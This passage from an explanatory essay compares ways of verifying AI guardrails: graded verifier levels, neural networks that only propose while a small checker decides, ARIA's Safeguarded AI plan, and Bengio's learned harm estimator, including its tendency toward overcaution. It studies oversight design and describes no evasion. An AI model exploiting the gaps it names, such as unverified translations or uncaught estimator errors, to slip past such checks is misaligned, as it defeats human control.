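A learned estimate that converges with more training is at level 6 or 7. A search that lists theories and reports that 0.05 of the prior remains unexplored comes close to level 8. The proof that unlisted theories fit the data badly would raise the search to level 9, because the outsider would then have a sound upper bound of 4.2% on the posterior probability of harm.

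The list grades only the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models separately, from 0 to 5, so a level 9 proof can depend on a level 2 world model. A machine-learned collection of causal models is at level 2 if people can test whether it gives enough weight to specific human-made models, and at level 3 if experts have audited it fully.

### Networks that only propose

In a hybrid design, a neural network proposes theories and proofs and a separate checker accepts or rejects them, so the network's mistakes can't get a false bound accepted.

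*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) applies this idea to software. An AI agent proposes lemmas and invariants, which are statements that stay true while a program runs, and a conventional verifier checks each proposal. But a neural network also translates the program into the verifier's language, and a mistranslation could lead to a valid proof about the wrong program. The paper therefore doesn't claim end-to-end verification.

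Several recent systems use language models to propose theories for Bayesian inference. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), a language model writes programs that might explain some examples, and the system gives each program a weight. The paper's guarantees apply to the exact posterior over infinitely many programs, which the system can't compute. They do not show that the sampled programs include all the plausible ones. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), which models human reasoning, has the same limitation because its model keeps only a small pool of theories that a language model proposed.

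In *Language and Experience* (2025), an agent learns the rules of games from play and from other players' advice. It uses simulations, which an outsider could repeat, to estimate how well each set of rules explains what happened. For the advice, it uses a language model to estimate how likely a player would be to give that advice if the rules were true. The language model's estimate affects the posterior, so an outsider would have to trust it as well as the simulations.

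ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is trying to build the tools for checked proposals on a larger scale. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) sets out a revised plan in which AI does the difficult search and the checker "stays small and trusted". The certificates would include branch-and-bound proofs, and a specification could limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The framework is also meant to handle Knightian uncertainty, in which people don't assign probabilities. The 4.2% limit treats the unlisted theories' predictions of harm similarly, because it allows them to take any value.

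The revised plan moves £18 million from machine-learning research to these tools. ARIA (2025) explains that the programme's leaders had come to expect many of the AI capabilities it needed to arrive soon anyway. They also thought it had become less likely that countries would agree in time to let powerful AI act only through a verified gatekeeper. The programme's initial focus is cybersecurity, where world models are much easier to write than in biology.

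### When the network has the final word

The argument for relying on a learned estimate is that it covers questions nobody can formalise. A guardrail might have to judge whether some advice would make a depressed person feel worse. Nobody can write down a complete class of theories about that person, let alone prove that the list of plausible ones is complete. If the guardrail required a certificate, it would have to withhold all such advice, including advice that would help. A learned estimator can answer in seconds, using what it learned from its training text.

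It can also allow for different meanings of "harm". Bengio wants the system to consider every plausible interpretation in human culture instead of learning from human-labelled examples. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* suggests representing the ambiguity as a distribution over formal definitions, but leaves open how to do it.

The disadvantage is that nothing catches the estimator's mistakes before the guardrail acts on them. Bengio considers failing to find a plausible theory the most serious mistake, because including an implausible one usually makes the guardrail too cautious, and a safety margin can allow for slightly wrong probabilities. To find missing theories, he proposes also sampling from a second, more exploratory network.

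A builder could combine the two approaches by requiring a certificate for approval and letting the learned estimator veto actions. The estimator could then wrongly block a safe action, but it couldn't get a dangerous one approved. Its warnings could also help someone who doesn't trust it. For example, if it flags that the DNA sequence might recombine with a common virus, and no theory in the certified class allows for that, a biologist can confirm the omission and reject the certificate.
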